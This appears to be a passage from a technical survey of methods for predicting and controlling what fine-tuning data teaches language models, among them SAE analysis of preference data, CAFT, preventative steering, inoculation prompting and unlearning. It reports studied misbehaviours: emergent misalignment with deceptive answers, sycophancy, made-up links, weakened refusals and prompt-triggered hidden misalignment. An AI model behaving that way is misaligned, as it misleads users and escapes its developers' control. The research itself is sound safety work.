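$$-\eta\,(x_t\cdot x)\,g_t.$$

The step pushes the model along $-g_t$ on every input that resembles the training input. A math question in plain English may be similar enough at this layer to get some of the same push, which is one way the pirate habit could spread.

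The formula also shows a weakness in weighting by activation. A feature that is inactive on the training text scores zero, even though the step still moves the model along that feature's direction. The list could therefore miss a concept that the text teaches the model to use in a new place.

The features that Goodfire's text promoted included "transitional phrases beginning with So" and "encouraging and positive language", which have little to do with math or pirates. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better tools for interpreting gradients. A gradient also describes only the next step from the current weights, whereas a training run takes thousands of steps. The example is an illustration and does not show how well such a list predicts what a model has learned by the end of training.

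### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

Bhalla and colleagues predicted which concepts a dataset would teach using a method that needs no gradients, then tested their predictions against a full training run. DPO reinforces what distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, so they looked for concepts on which the two differ.

Their data came from Dolci, a public post-training collection from Ai2 with about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. (They report using layer 24 in the main text but layer 20 in the appendix.) They worked with clusters of features because single features are often too narrow to count as a lesson.

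Their feature-first procedure starts from concepts in the answers and finds the parts of the dataset that favour them:

1. Group the features that tend to fire on the same texts. This gave 814 clusters.
2. For each pair, record the share of tokens on which each feature fires, separately for the chosen and the rejected answer.
3. Add the two answers' firing rates together for each feature cluster, and group pairs with similar totals. This gave 512 groups of pairs on similar topics, with a median size of 401.
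4. For pair $i$ and feature cluster $R_m$, compute

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>0.01\}\Big),$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the firing rates of feature $g$ in the chosen and rejected answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

5. Subtract the average of $u_{i,m}$ outside a group of pairs from the average inside it. Call the result $\Delta$.

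Suppose a cluster has ten pirate features, and six of them pass the threshold in the chosen answer but two in the rejected one. Then $u$ is $(6-2)/10 = 0.4$. If $u$ averages 0.30 for pairs about arithmetic and 0.05 for all other pairs, $\Delta$ is 0.25, so the preference for pirate speech is stronger in arithmetic pairs than in the others.

The third step groups pairs by totals to avoid circular reasoning. If the researchers had grouped pairs by how their answers differ, a difference within a group would only reflect how the group was formed. The subtraction in the last step corrects for general differences between chosen and rejected answers. For example, if chosen answers are longer, features have more chances to fire in them. But the subtraction also removes anything the dataset teaches evenly throughout. If $u$ averaged 0.30 for pirate speech on every topic, $\Delta$ would be zero everywhere.

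Bhalla and colleagues then recomputed $\Delta$ on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, kept only the results with the same sign in both halves, and ranked them by the smaller of the two values. A lesson with $\Delta = 0.28$ in one half and 0.22 in the other would be ranked by 0.22. The sign check is weak by itself, because a combination with no real effect passes it half the time, and there are about 417,000 combinations of the 814 feature clusters and 512 groups. The ranking probably does more than the sign check to filter out chance results.

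Their prompt-first procedure clusters the features that fire on prompts, and separately clusters the answer features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences vary together. For each prompt cluster, it takes the prompts that express the cluster most strongly and compares the differences between their chosen and rejected answers with those in the rest of the dataset. This can distinguish lessons that look the same in an overall count. For example, if refusals are more common among chosen answers, the data might be teaching the model to refuse only unsafe requests, or to refuse harmless requests for advice as well.

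The language model GPT-5-mini turned the clusters into readable hypotheses by describing examples from them. These descriptions did not affect the statistics, so an error in one would mislead the reader without changing the ranking.

### Predictions and results for Dolci

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The feature-first predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the prompt-first predictions accounted for 58%. The researchers had expected the prompt-first result to be lower, because many prompt clusters each make up only about 0.1% of the data and may be too small to change the model noticeably.

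$R^2$ can be 0.9 even when many predictions are wrong. For example, the method might correctly predict that 20 of 100 clusters change by 10 points, some up and some down. For the other 80, the predicted and actual changes might all be 1 point in size, but in unrelated directions. $R^2$ would then be about 0.92, although the method would predict the direction of change no better than chance for 80 of the 100 clusters. A few large changes, in formatting for instance, could dominate the real result in the same way.

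The test also used prompts from the training data, and it used the same SAE to make the predictions and measure the changes. The test is good evidence that DPO reproduced the main differences in the data, as far as the SAE could represent them. Separate tests were needed to determine whether the model had learned a particular behaviour that would appear on new prompts.

The feature-first procedure mostly found general properties of the answers, such as formatting, stock refusal phrases and an assistant-like tone. It also found pairs that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. As predicted, the model did worse on benchmarks of harmful requests after DPO. In one example, the SFT model refuses and redirects the user, while the DPO model mostly complies and adds disclaimers. But the DPO model also refused fewer harmless requests, so "refuse less often" may describe the lesson better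 than "comply with harmful requests".

The prompt-first procedure found narrower lessons, and the researchers tested four of them. The first two were writing fan fiction with questionable content and flattering users who asked about physics. To test these, the researchers wrote new prompts based on the cluster and had GPT-5.5 rate the answers. For the third, they asked the model which benchmark a given question came from. For the fourth, they counted the links in the model's answers on sensitive topics and found that nearly all of the links were made up. All four behaviours were more common after DPO than before.

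Bhalla and colleagues describe the findings they report as some of the most interesting and egregious, so these four are not a random sample of the ranking. The four findings confirm that the procedure can find real lessons, but estimating how many highly ranked entries are false alarms would require testing a random sample of them in the same way.

The physics result also shows how much the wording of a hypothesis matters. The SFT model already scored high on benchmarks of general sycophancy, and DPO changed the score only slightly. The researchers found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics cluster. A developer who shortened the hypothesis to "sycophancy" would have predicted a much broader change than occurred.

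### Preference data described outside Goodfire

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Meta, 2026) uses SAEs to describe preference data without looking inside the model that will learn from it. For each of seven datasets, the researchers converted the answers into embeddings and trained a separate SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. Each SAE had only 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair.

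GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature from five pairs. A second model then used the description to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs showed the concept more, and the researchers discarded features whose activations did not correlate significantly with these judgments. For each remaining feature $z_j$, they estimated its effect on people's choices with

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

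where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ prevents a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for something that long answers tend to contain. The table shows how some features changed an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | The answer… | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
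| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena voters tended to choose answers with unsafe content over refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred answers that deflected requests for such content. Developers often combine these datasets, and the results suggest that doing so can give a model contradictory lessons.

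The features captured much of what can be predicted about people's choices. Their average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the preferences and 0.5 for guessing. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had also written reasons for their choices, which the SAE never used. At least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

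They then tested whether the pairs picked out by the refusal feature affected what a model learned. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the labels on those pairs had changed. However, a language model trained with that reward model might learn something slightly different.

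Two papers on reward models built from SAE features give smaller examples. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether their activations correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. The positive ones include a feature for calculation and programming and another for ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) looked at the ten features of Gemma 2 9B that best separated preferred from rejected answers to questions about truthfulness. It counts four of them as relevant to judging whether a statement is correct, including one described as "Concluding or summarizing statements". Such lists need careful reading even when the features predict preferences well.

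### Why a listed concept may not be the lesson

If two concepts always occur together in the data, as correct arithmetic and pirate speech did for the toy network, the list will contain both, but it can't be used to predict which one the model will learn. The toy network split the credit equally between them, but a larger model might rely mostly on whichever is easier to learn.

The sustainability result shows how this could cause trouble. Movva and colleagues doubt that Community Alignment's annotators object to sustainability, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The intended lesson would then be to stay on topic, but a model could learn to avoid mentioning sustainability even where it matters. The researchers note that their features only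 correlate with people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't influence those choices.

A behaviour can also have sources that the analysis didn't cover. Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs that matched the questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest the model already tended to write such fiction, and other, related preference pairs strengthened that tendency.

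Concepts missing from the dictionary are harder to handle because the developer has nothing to investigate. The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues used explained 83% of the variance in activations on Dolci's preference data, and a concept encoded in the remaining 17% would not show up in any cluster. Some of their filters also remove rare concepts. For example, the prompt-first procedure ignores features that appear in fewer than 200 examples.

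Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method would probably find the pirate speech in the pirate data but miss the arithmetic. A developer who saw only those results might conclude that the data taught nothing useful and discard it.

### Comparing the model before and after training

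Some behaviours that a model learns are difficult to predict because they don't appear in the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. A list of concepts in the training data might include "security vulnerabilities", but there would be no obvious reason to include "humans should be enslaved by AI".

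*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from Mila and McGill University, introduces MNEME, a method for finding the side effects of a change to a model by comparing the model before and after. It does not need the data that caused the change, but it does need the changed model. It can therefore predict which tests the changed model will do worse on, but only after training.

The method has four steps:

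1. Run both models on about 200 million tokens of unrelated text, such as web pages or ordinary conversations.
2. Train a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder reads both models' activations together, and each decoder rebuilds the activations of one model from the same list of features.
3. Estimate how strongly each feature contributes to each model's activations. If the contribution is greater in the changed model, training amplified the feature, and if it is smaller, training suppressed it.
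4. Have a language model describe each feature and assign it to a category.

Kassem and colleagues checked whether the resulting categories matched the subjects or behaviours that the change had affected. In one test, they removed hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. Such removal can also damage harmless knowledge of related subjects. In another, they fine-tuned a model on just ten examples, which taught absolute obedience but contained nothing explicitly toxic. As a baseline, they had GPT-4o guess from the fine-tuning topic what would be affected.

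| Change to the model | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous knowledge, three models | Affected school and college subjects | 92–98% | Well below MNEME | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Affected subjects | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Harmful behaviours | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of obedience | Harmful behaviours | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
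| Ordinary instruction data | Harmful behaviours | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

These figures come from the results sections. The paper's introduction gives lower ones for two of the tests, 50% for emergent misalignment and 85% for ordinary instruction data.

The tests of harmful behaviours after training on insecure code and on obedience can't show how often MNEME raises a false alarm. Its precision in them is 100% and its accuracy equals its recall, which is only possible if every item tested was a real side effect. A method that flagged everything would therefore have scored 100%. The figures for subjects affected by the insecure code are inconsistent, because MNEME's precision of 91.5% implies that some of the subjects tested were unaffected, while the scores for GPT-4o's guess imply that none were.

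GPT-4o's poor score on emergent misalignment suggests that knowing the topic of the data is not enough to predict this kind of effect. But on ordinary instruction data, its prediction was slightly better than MNEME's. Kassem and colleagues think GPT-4o had inferred that fine-tuning on such data can make a model forget its safety training.

They also ran the fine-tuning data through the crosscoder and compared the most active features with those MNEME had identified. Only 40% of the features had descriptions that overlapped by more than 90%, so a developer who inspected only the data would have seen a noticeably different list. A developer could combine the two methods by inspecting the data first, then fine-tuning a trial copy of the model and comparing it with the original before deciding what to prevent in the real run. This requires an extra training run, and a concept missing from both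 dictionaries would still go unnoticed.

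## Changing activations while the model is fine-tuned

A developer who expects a dataset to teach pirate speech, and who has a direction for it, can edit the activations during fine-tuning so that the weights learn something else. Three such edits are easy to confuse: removing the direction from the gradient, removing it from the activations, and adding it to the activations. Only the third can remove the training pressure to learn pirate speech, even though it adds the trait the developer wants to avoid.

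### Three edits to one layer

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the edited layer and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation that the later layers receive. As in the ablation of a cluster, $Q$ holds the directions that span the unwanted concept, and $v$ is a single direction that produces it.

| Edit | Activation that later layers receive | Gradient that earlier layers receive |
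|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | $h$ | $g - QQ^\top g$ |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) | $h - QQ^\top h$ | $g - QQ^\top g$ |
| Preventative steering | $h + \alpha v$ | $g$ |

The developer makes the edit at every training step and drops it when training ends.

A linear model shows how the edits differ. Suppose its output is

$$y = s + wp + q.$$

Here $s$ is the contribution of a skill, which other training examples hold at 2. The activation's projection on the known pirate direction is $p$, and $w$ is how strongly the later layers act on it. The term $q$ covers pirate speech produced by any other route, such as an unknown direction or a later layer. At the start $w=1$ and $p=q=0$, so the model can talk like a pirate but does not do so unasked. The training text has a target of 3. The skill supplies 2, and the trait must supply the remaining 1. The loss $(3-y)^2$ has gradient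 $-2(3-y)w$ with respect to $p$ and $-2(3-y)$ with respect to $q$.

| Edit | First output | Gradient for $p$ | Gradient for $q$ | Pirate contribution after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient projection | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1, all through $q$ |
| CAFT | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1, all through $q$ |
| Preventative steering, $\alpha=1$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient projection and CAFT both block $p$, but the output is still 1 short of the target, so gradient descent raises $q$ instead. Preventative steering supplies the missing 1 with an added vector, so the loss is zero and gradient descent changes no weights. When the developer removes the vector, the output falls back to 2, which comes from the skill alone.

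CAFT can succeed where gradient projection fails. Suppose the text activates the pirate direction, so $p=1$, but the later layers don't use it, so $w=0$. The gradient for $w$ is $-2(3-y)p=-2$. Gradient projection doesn't change this gradient, because it edits only the gradient passed back to the earlier layers, so the later layers learn to use the direction. CAFT sets the reading to 0, which makes the gradient for $w$ 0 as well. Preventative steering has no effect on the output here, which stays at 2, because the later layers don't use the added vector either. It works only with a direction that already causes the trait, and in AxBench good detectors were often poor at steering.

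The result also depends on the vector's strength $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights still learn the other half of the trait. At $\alpha = 3$, the output is 5, so training pushes the pirate contribution down to −2, and removing the vector then leaves an output of 0. A fixed vector also adds the same amount to every text, although real texts differ in how much of the trait they contain.

Goodfire's essay warns that gradient projection fails but reports no experiment to support this. The linear model shows that a second route is enough to cause the failure, but not how quickly a large model would learn one.

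### Choosing what to remove or add

Casademunt and colleagues introduced CAFT in 2025. As Riché, Tan and colleagues describe in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the method goes through all three steps of finding, describing and acting:

1. Fine-tune a trial copy of the model on the data, then subtract the original model's activations from the copy's.
2. Split the differences into candidate directions, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the differences vary most.
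3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model with the selected directions projected out.

The candidates come from what training changed, so the developer does not have to guess where the model stores the concept. However, the projection covers only the directions that somebody recognised, and any others can serve as $q$.

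In their work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations at one layer, at every token, throughout fine-tuning. They derive the vector from contrasting prompts. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering in reinforcement learning to vary the answers that the model learns from.

Bhalla and colleagues tested steering during training on traits they had planted themselves. They rewrote 5% of the SFT answers in Dolci to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs whose chosen answer showed it. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a standard set of test questions. Steering towards a trait during training made it much rarer, though the effect varied in size between traits. This is a favourable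 test for steering because the researchers knew which trait to look for and could generate clean examples of it.

### Supplying the trait with a prompt

Inoculation prompting replaces the vector used in preventative steering with a temporary instruction in the training prompts, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In the linear model, the prompt would supply the missing 1. Bhalla and colleagues derive both methods from one formula, as ways of "explaining away" a concept. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in real reinforcement learning runs.

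The trait doesn't disappear, though. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models that had learned to write insecure code under such a prompt. They showed no emergent misalignment with an ordinary system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" partly did. The models had learned to make the behaviour depend on the prompt. Riché and colleagues found that much less obvious prompts could also trigger the unwanted behaviour, including prompts with the same sentence structure as the training prompt, prompts that mention evil in a harmless way, and even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant".

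Part of the trouble is that every training example carries the inoculation prompt, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait and repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run. It paired these examples with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest. This reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts in all six combinations of model and traits, with three training runs each, and on average kept more of the wanted trait. The models still showed the unwanted trait when explicitly asked for it.

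Mistaking mixed examples for clean ones caused considerably more leakage, while giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer who uses a probe to pick the clean examples should therefore set its threshold to accept only those it scores as most likely to be clean, even if this leaves very few.

### Inoculation adapters and a comparison of methods

A prompt can only supply a trait that it can elicit. Riché and colleagues, who work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replace it with an adapter, a small set of LoRA weights:

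1. Train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. These can come from an unrelated dataset.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

In a gated version, the model also learns how strongly to apply the frozen adapter at each token, so the strength no longer has to be the same for every text. In another version, the gates also weaken the second adapter wherever they strengthen the first.

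The researchers compared these adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and a penalty for moving away from the original model on neutral text. They used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and nine setups, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one setup, the training data were French answers recommending dangerous extreme sports. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment.

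A language model judged most of the answers to new questions, and the researchers rescaled the scores within each setup. For both traits, 0 is the level before fine-tuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on clean data, and for the unwanted trait, it is the level after ordinary training on the mixed data. Suppose both rates started at zero. If 60% of a model's answers were in French where training on clean data would have given 80%, the model would score 0.75 on the wanted trait. If 10% were harmful where ordinary training would have given 40%, it would score 0.25 on the unwanted one.

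On average, the three adapter methods gave the best trade-offs. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than prompting or preventative steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. The version with gates on both adapters kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering. CAFT gave worse trade-offs than these methods, and the penalty for moving away from the original model did worst overall.

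The ranking is uncertain because the results varied greatly between setups and the averages have wide confidence intervals. Riché and colleagues also designed the top-ranked method, although they gave two of the other methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering, an advantage. In the four setups on emergent misalignment, they tried three versions of each and reported the best result.

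CAFT had no such selection, and the tested version differs from the original. It took its candidate directions from a model with the inoculation adapter attached rather than from a trial copy trained on the real data. This keeps the wanted trait out of the candidates but could miss directions that matter only in the real data. The tested version kept at most five directions in each of three layers, and only those that a language model rated as relevant. CAFT's low position may be due as much to this choice of directions as to ablation itself.

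Three of the nine setups used traits that prompts could not reliably elicit: writing in a cipher, producing hate speech, and sycophancy in a model without instruction training. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups. CAFT did slightly better, preventative steering worked in two of them, and the adapters worked to some extent in all three. In the cipher setup, the training answers were all in encoded French, with no plain French words. Models trained with the adapters learned to write in French but did not reliably learn the cipher.

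A control experiment supports the idea that the adapter works by supplying the trait. A random adapter of the same size made no difference compared with ordinary training, and an adapter for an unrelated trait helped less than the matching one. The basic adapter added no hidden triggers in the three setups that tested for them. The gated versions did add some, but all were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

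These results weaken the case for the three-step proposal, because the best average trade-offs came from methods that skip finding and describing units. These methods need only examples of the trait, which the persona-vector recipe has to generate anyway. Units would still have an advantage if they revealed a trait that nobody had thought to collect examples of.

### Side effects on refusal

A persona vector can supply more than the trait it is named after. Supporters of preventative steering recommended it partly because it preserves a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, while adding the matching persona vector at strengths from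 0 to 3.

The table gives attack success on HarmBench (the share of harmful requests that the model carried out) and how strongly the model still showed the trait. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

| Model | Data and vector | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
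| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

With the hallucination vector, attack success fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than hallucination did. Most of that drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the answers remained coherent. A developer who checked only general ability and hallucination would have concluded that the vector had very little effect.

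The side effect was mostly welcome in this case, and the training data probably explains it. Without steering, attacks succeeded much more often after training on hallucination than after training on sycophancy, so the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may largely counteract this. A model that makes up an answer is answering when it could have declined, so a hallucination vector plausibly includes some willingness to comply. Adding that willingness during training would keep the weights from learning it, just as the pirate vector does with pirate speech.

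But the researchers did not measure attack success for the original models, so it's unclear whether steering restored the old level of refusal or went beyond it. They also tested refusal only on unsafe requests, so their tests could not detect whether a model refused harmless ones more often.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied across benchmarks. For Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench result did not change, the score on a second benchmark fell from 67% to 61% (lower is better), and compliance with a third benchmark's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the small shifts could be chance. The fall in attack success after hallucination steering is much less likely to be chance because it appears in all three models.

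### Steering on chosen or rejected answers

In preference training, the developer must also choose which answer to steer on. Bhalla and colleagues faced this choice when they tried to stop Dolci's preference data from weakening refusal. In some of the dataset's pairs, the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses.

To amplify refusal, they first steered the model while it processed the chosen answers. After training, they added the refusal vector to the models at a range of strengths and recorded how often they refused. The vector had lost some of its effect on the model trained with steering, and recomputing it from that model restored only part of that effect. The linear model suggests how this can happen. If the vector leaves the output off target, the gradient for $w$ is not zero, so training can change how strongly the later layers respond to the vector.

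The researchers then added the refusal vector on the rejected answers instead, where the data teach the model to avoid refusing. The vector could then account for the refusals in those answers. This worked better and left the refusal direction more usable. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is that training pushes a model to work around steering that opposes what the data teach. They didn't test this separately, but it fits Goodfire's general advice against fighting gradient descent. Inoculation prompting didn't consistently improve refusals, and they dropped it from these experiments.

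### Confining fine-tuning to existing features

SAE-FT protects everything a model already represents, so the developer does not have to name a concept to block. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) developed the method for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Fine-tuning CLIP on one set of images improves its accuracy on those images but often reduces its accuracy on other kinds, such as sketches of the same objects.

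One study trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the original model and applied it to three fine-tuned models to see what fine-tuning changes. One model's weights were an average of the original and fine-tuned weights. Another was fine-tuned with a penalty on the squared distance between its activations and the original model's.

| Model | Variance the SAE fails to explain | Original features still in use |
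|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% |
| Averaged weights | 0.65 | 43% |
| Distance penalty | 0.23 | 67% |

A value above 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is worse than an all-zero vector, so the old dictionary no longer describes the model after ordinary fine-tuning. The distance penalty keeps the dictionary valid, but a third of the features still change because the penalty applies equally in all directions.

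SAE-FT adds a penalty stated in terms of features. Let $r^0$ and $r$ be an image's activations in the original and the fine-tuned model, with feature strengths $z^0$ and $z$ from the frozen SAE. The loss gains the terms

$$\lambda_1\big\|(r-r^0) - W_{\text{dec}}(z-z^0)\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{k:\,z^0_k=0} |z_k|,$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The first term penalises any change that the dictionary cannot express. The second penalises features that were inactive on this image in the original model. Suppose CLIP mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck, with "ladder" at strength 1 and "red paint" at 2. Fine-tuning can raise "ladder" to 2 and lower "red paint" to 1 without any cost from the second term. Activating "asphalt" at 0.5, which the original model did not do for this image, would add $0.5\lambda_2/n$.

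Morelli and colleagues report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and its altered versions. They also say that the plain distance penalty alone recovers most of the robustness, so the features contribute more to control and interpretation than to accuracy.

The second term would only partly solve the pirate problem. On a plain arithmetic question, the pirate feature is inactive, so the penalty would discourage fine-tuning from turning it on. But the feature is already active on text in pirate speech, and the penalty wouldn't stop training from strengthening it there. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model, where each answer contains many tokens and a developer may want the model to learn new combinations of features.

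### Removing a learned concept through its features

If the model has already learned an unwanted concept, the developer can fine-tune again to remove it. Ablating its SAE features during use would hide the concept, but anyone with access to the weights could leave the ablation out. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, instead train the weights so that the features no longer activate. Their method needs a target set of texts about the concept and a retain set of related but harmless texts:

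1. For each feature, count the tokens on which it is active in each set, and shortlist those with the largest excess in the target set.
2. Divide each shortlisted feature's total activation on the target set by its total on the retain set, and discard features with a low ratio.
3. Train a LoRA adapter to lower the remaining features on target texts. Two further penalties keep the activations close to the original model's on retain texts and on a few fluent sentences about the subject.

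The ratio filters out features for common words. A feature for "the" that is active on 50,000 target tokens and 49,000 retain tokens has a larger excess than a virology feature active on 900 and 100. But if each feature fires with constant strength, the ratio is 1.02 for "the" and 9 for virology. The selection doesn't use feature descriptions, so an inaccurate automatic label can't distort it, but a poorly matched retain set can.

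Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They compared it with two methods that change whole activations instead of selected features. RMU pushes activations on target texts towards a random direction, and ELM trains the model to treat the subject like a harmless alternative. These are the results for biology in Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions.

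| Model | Hazardous questions | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more of the hazardous knowledge than the other methods and did less damage to knowledge of ordinary biology, although the model's fluency on the subject still fell noticeably. Across two models and two subjects, CRISP scored 3 to 8 points higher overall than the better rival method. For cybersecurity in Gemma 2 2B, however, it scored 49.0, below the original model's 52.6, so the damage outweighed the benefit by the researchers' own measure.

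Virology is a broad subject for which a general dictionary is likely to have features. A narrow target, such as everything a model knows about one person, is harder. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace part of the difficulty to the way SAEs learn. In a simplified model with uncorrelated concepts, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_j E_j(1-C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared length of concept $j$'s part of the activation and $C_j$ is the share of it that the SAE captures. In one layer of a Qwen model, they measured about 329 times as much variance in the three main background directions as in the three main directions left over for the authors they wanted the model to forget. With $E=329$ for the background and 1 for the target, capturing 1% more of the background lowers the loss by 3.29. Capturing the whole target lowers it by only 1. An SAE with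 limited capacity therefore tends to mix the target into broader features, and removing those damages other knowledge.

Zehavi and colleagues' method, SCALPEL, trains a special SAE for each request. The training rewards features that stay the same across paraphrases of facts about one author and differ from those on other text. On a benchmark of fictional authors, SCALPEL was much more selective than standard SAE features and competitive with methods that change the weights. But it only subtracts features while the model runs, so unlike CRISP, it does not change the model permanently. Zehavi and colleagues did not try combining the two methods by fine-tuning against SCALPEL's more selective features.

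## Assigning concepts to chosen parts of a network during training

The methods described so far search for a concept that a network has already learned. A developer can instead choose a place for the concept before training starts and design the training to put it there. Gradient routing does this by limiting which weights each example can change, while concept bottlenecks train named units to match labels. Either way, the developer knows from the start which part of the network to read or remove, and doesn't need an explainer to work out what it means. The developer still has to check that this part contains the whole concept and little else.

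### The masked backward pass

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass, in which backpropagation computes the gradient. The network still computes its output as usual. On the way back, the method multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask, a list of numbers that the developer sets for each text or token. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. For one layer, the method fits in a single line:

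$$x = m\cdot \text{act} + (1-m)\cdot \text{stopgrad}(\text{act}).$$

Here $\text{act}$ is the layer's activation, $m$ is the mask and $x$ is what the next layer receives. The stopgrad function returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. Since $m$ and $1-m$ add up to 1, $x$ equals $\text{act}$, so the mask has no effect on the output. But the derivative of $x$ with respect to $\text{act}$ is $m$, so the mask scales the gradient that flows back.

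Suppose a developer wants the second of two neurons to handle pirate speech and gives every labelled pirate text the mask (0, 1). Each neuron multiplies an input of 1 by an input weight of 0.5, and the network multiplies each activation by an output weight of 0.5. The score is therefore $0.5\times0.5 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.5$. If the desired score is 1, the weights get these gradients:

| Weight | Ordinary training | Gradient routing | Selective gradient masking |
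|---|---|---|---|
| Into neuron 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Into neuron 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From neuron 1 to the score | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
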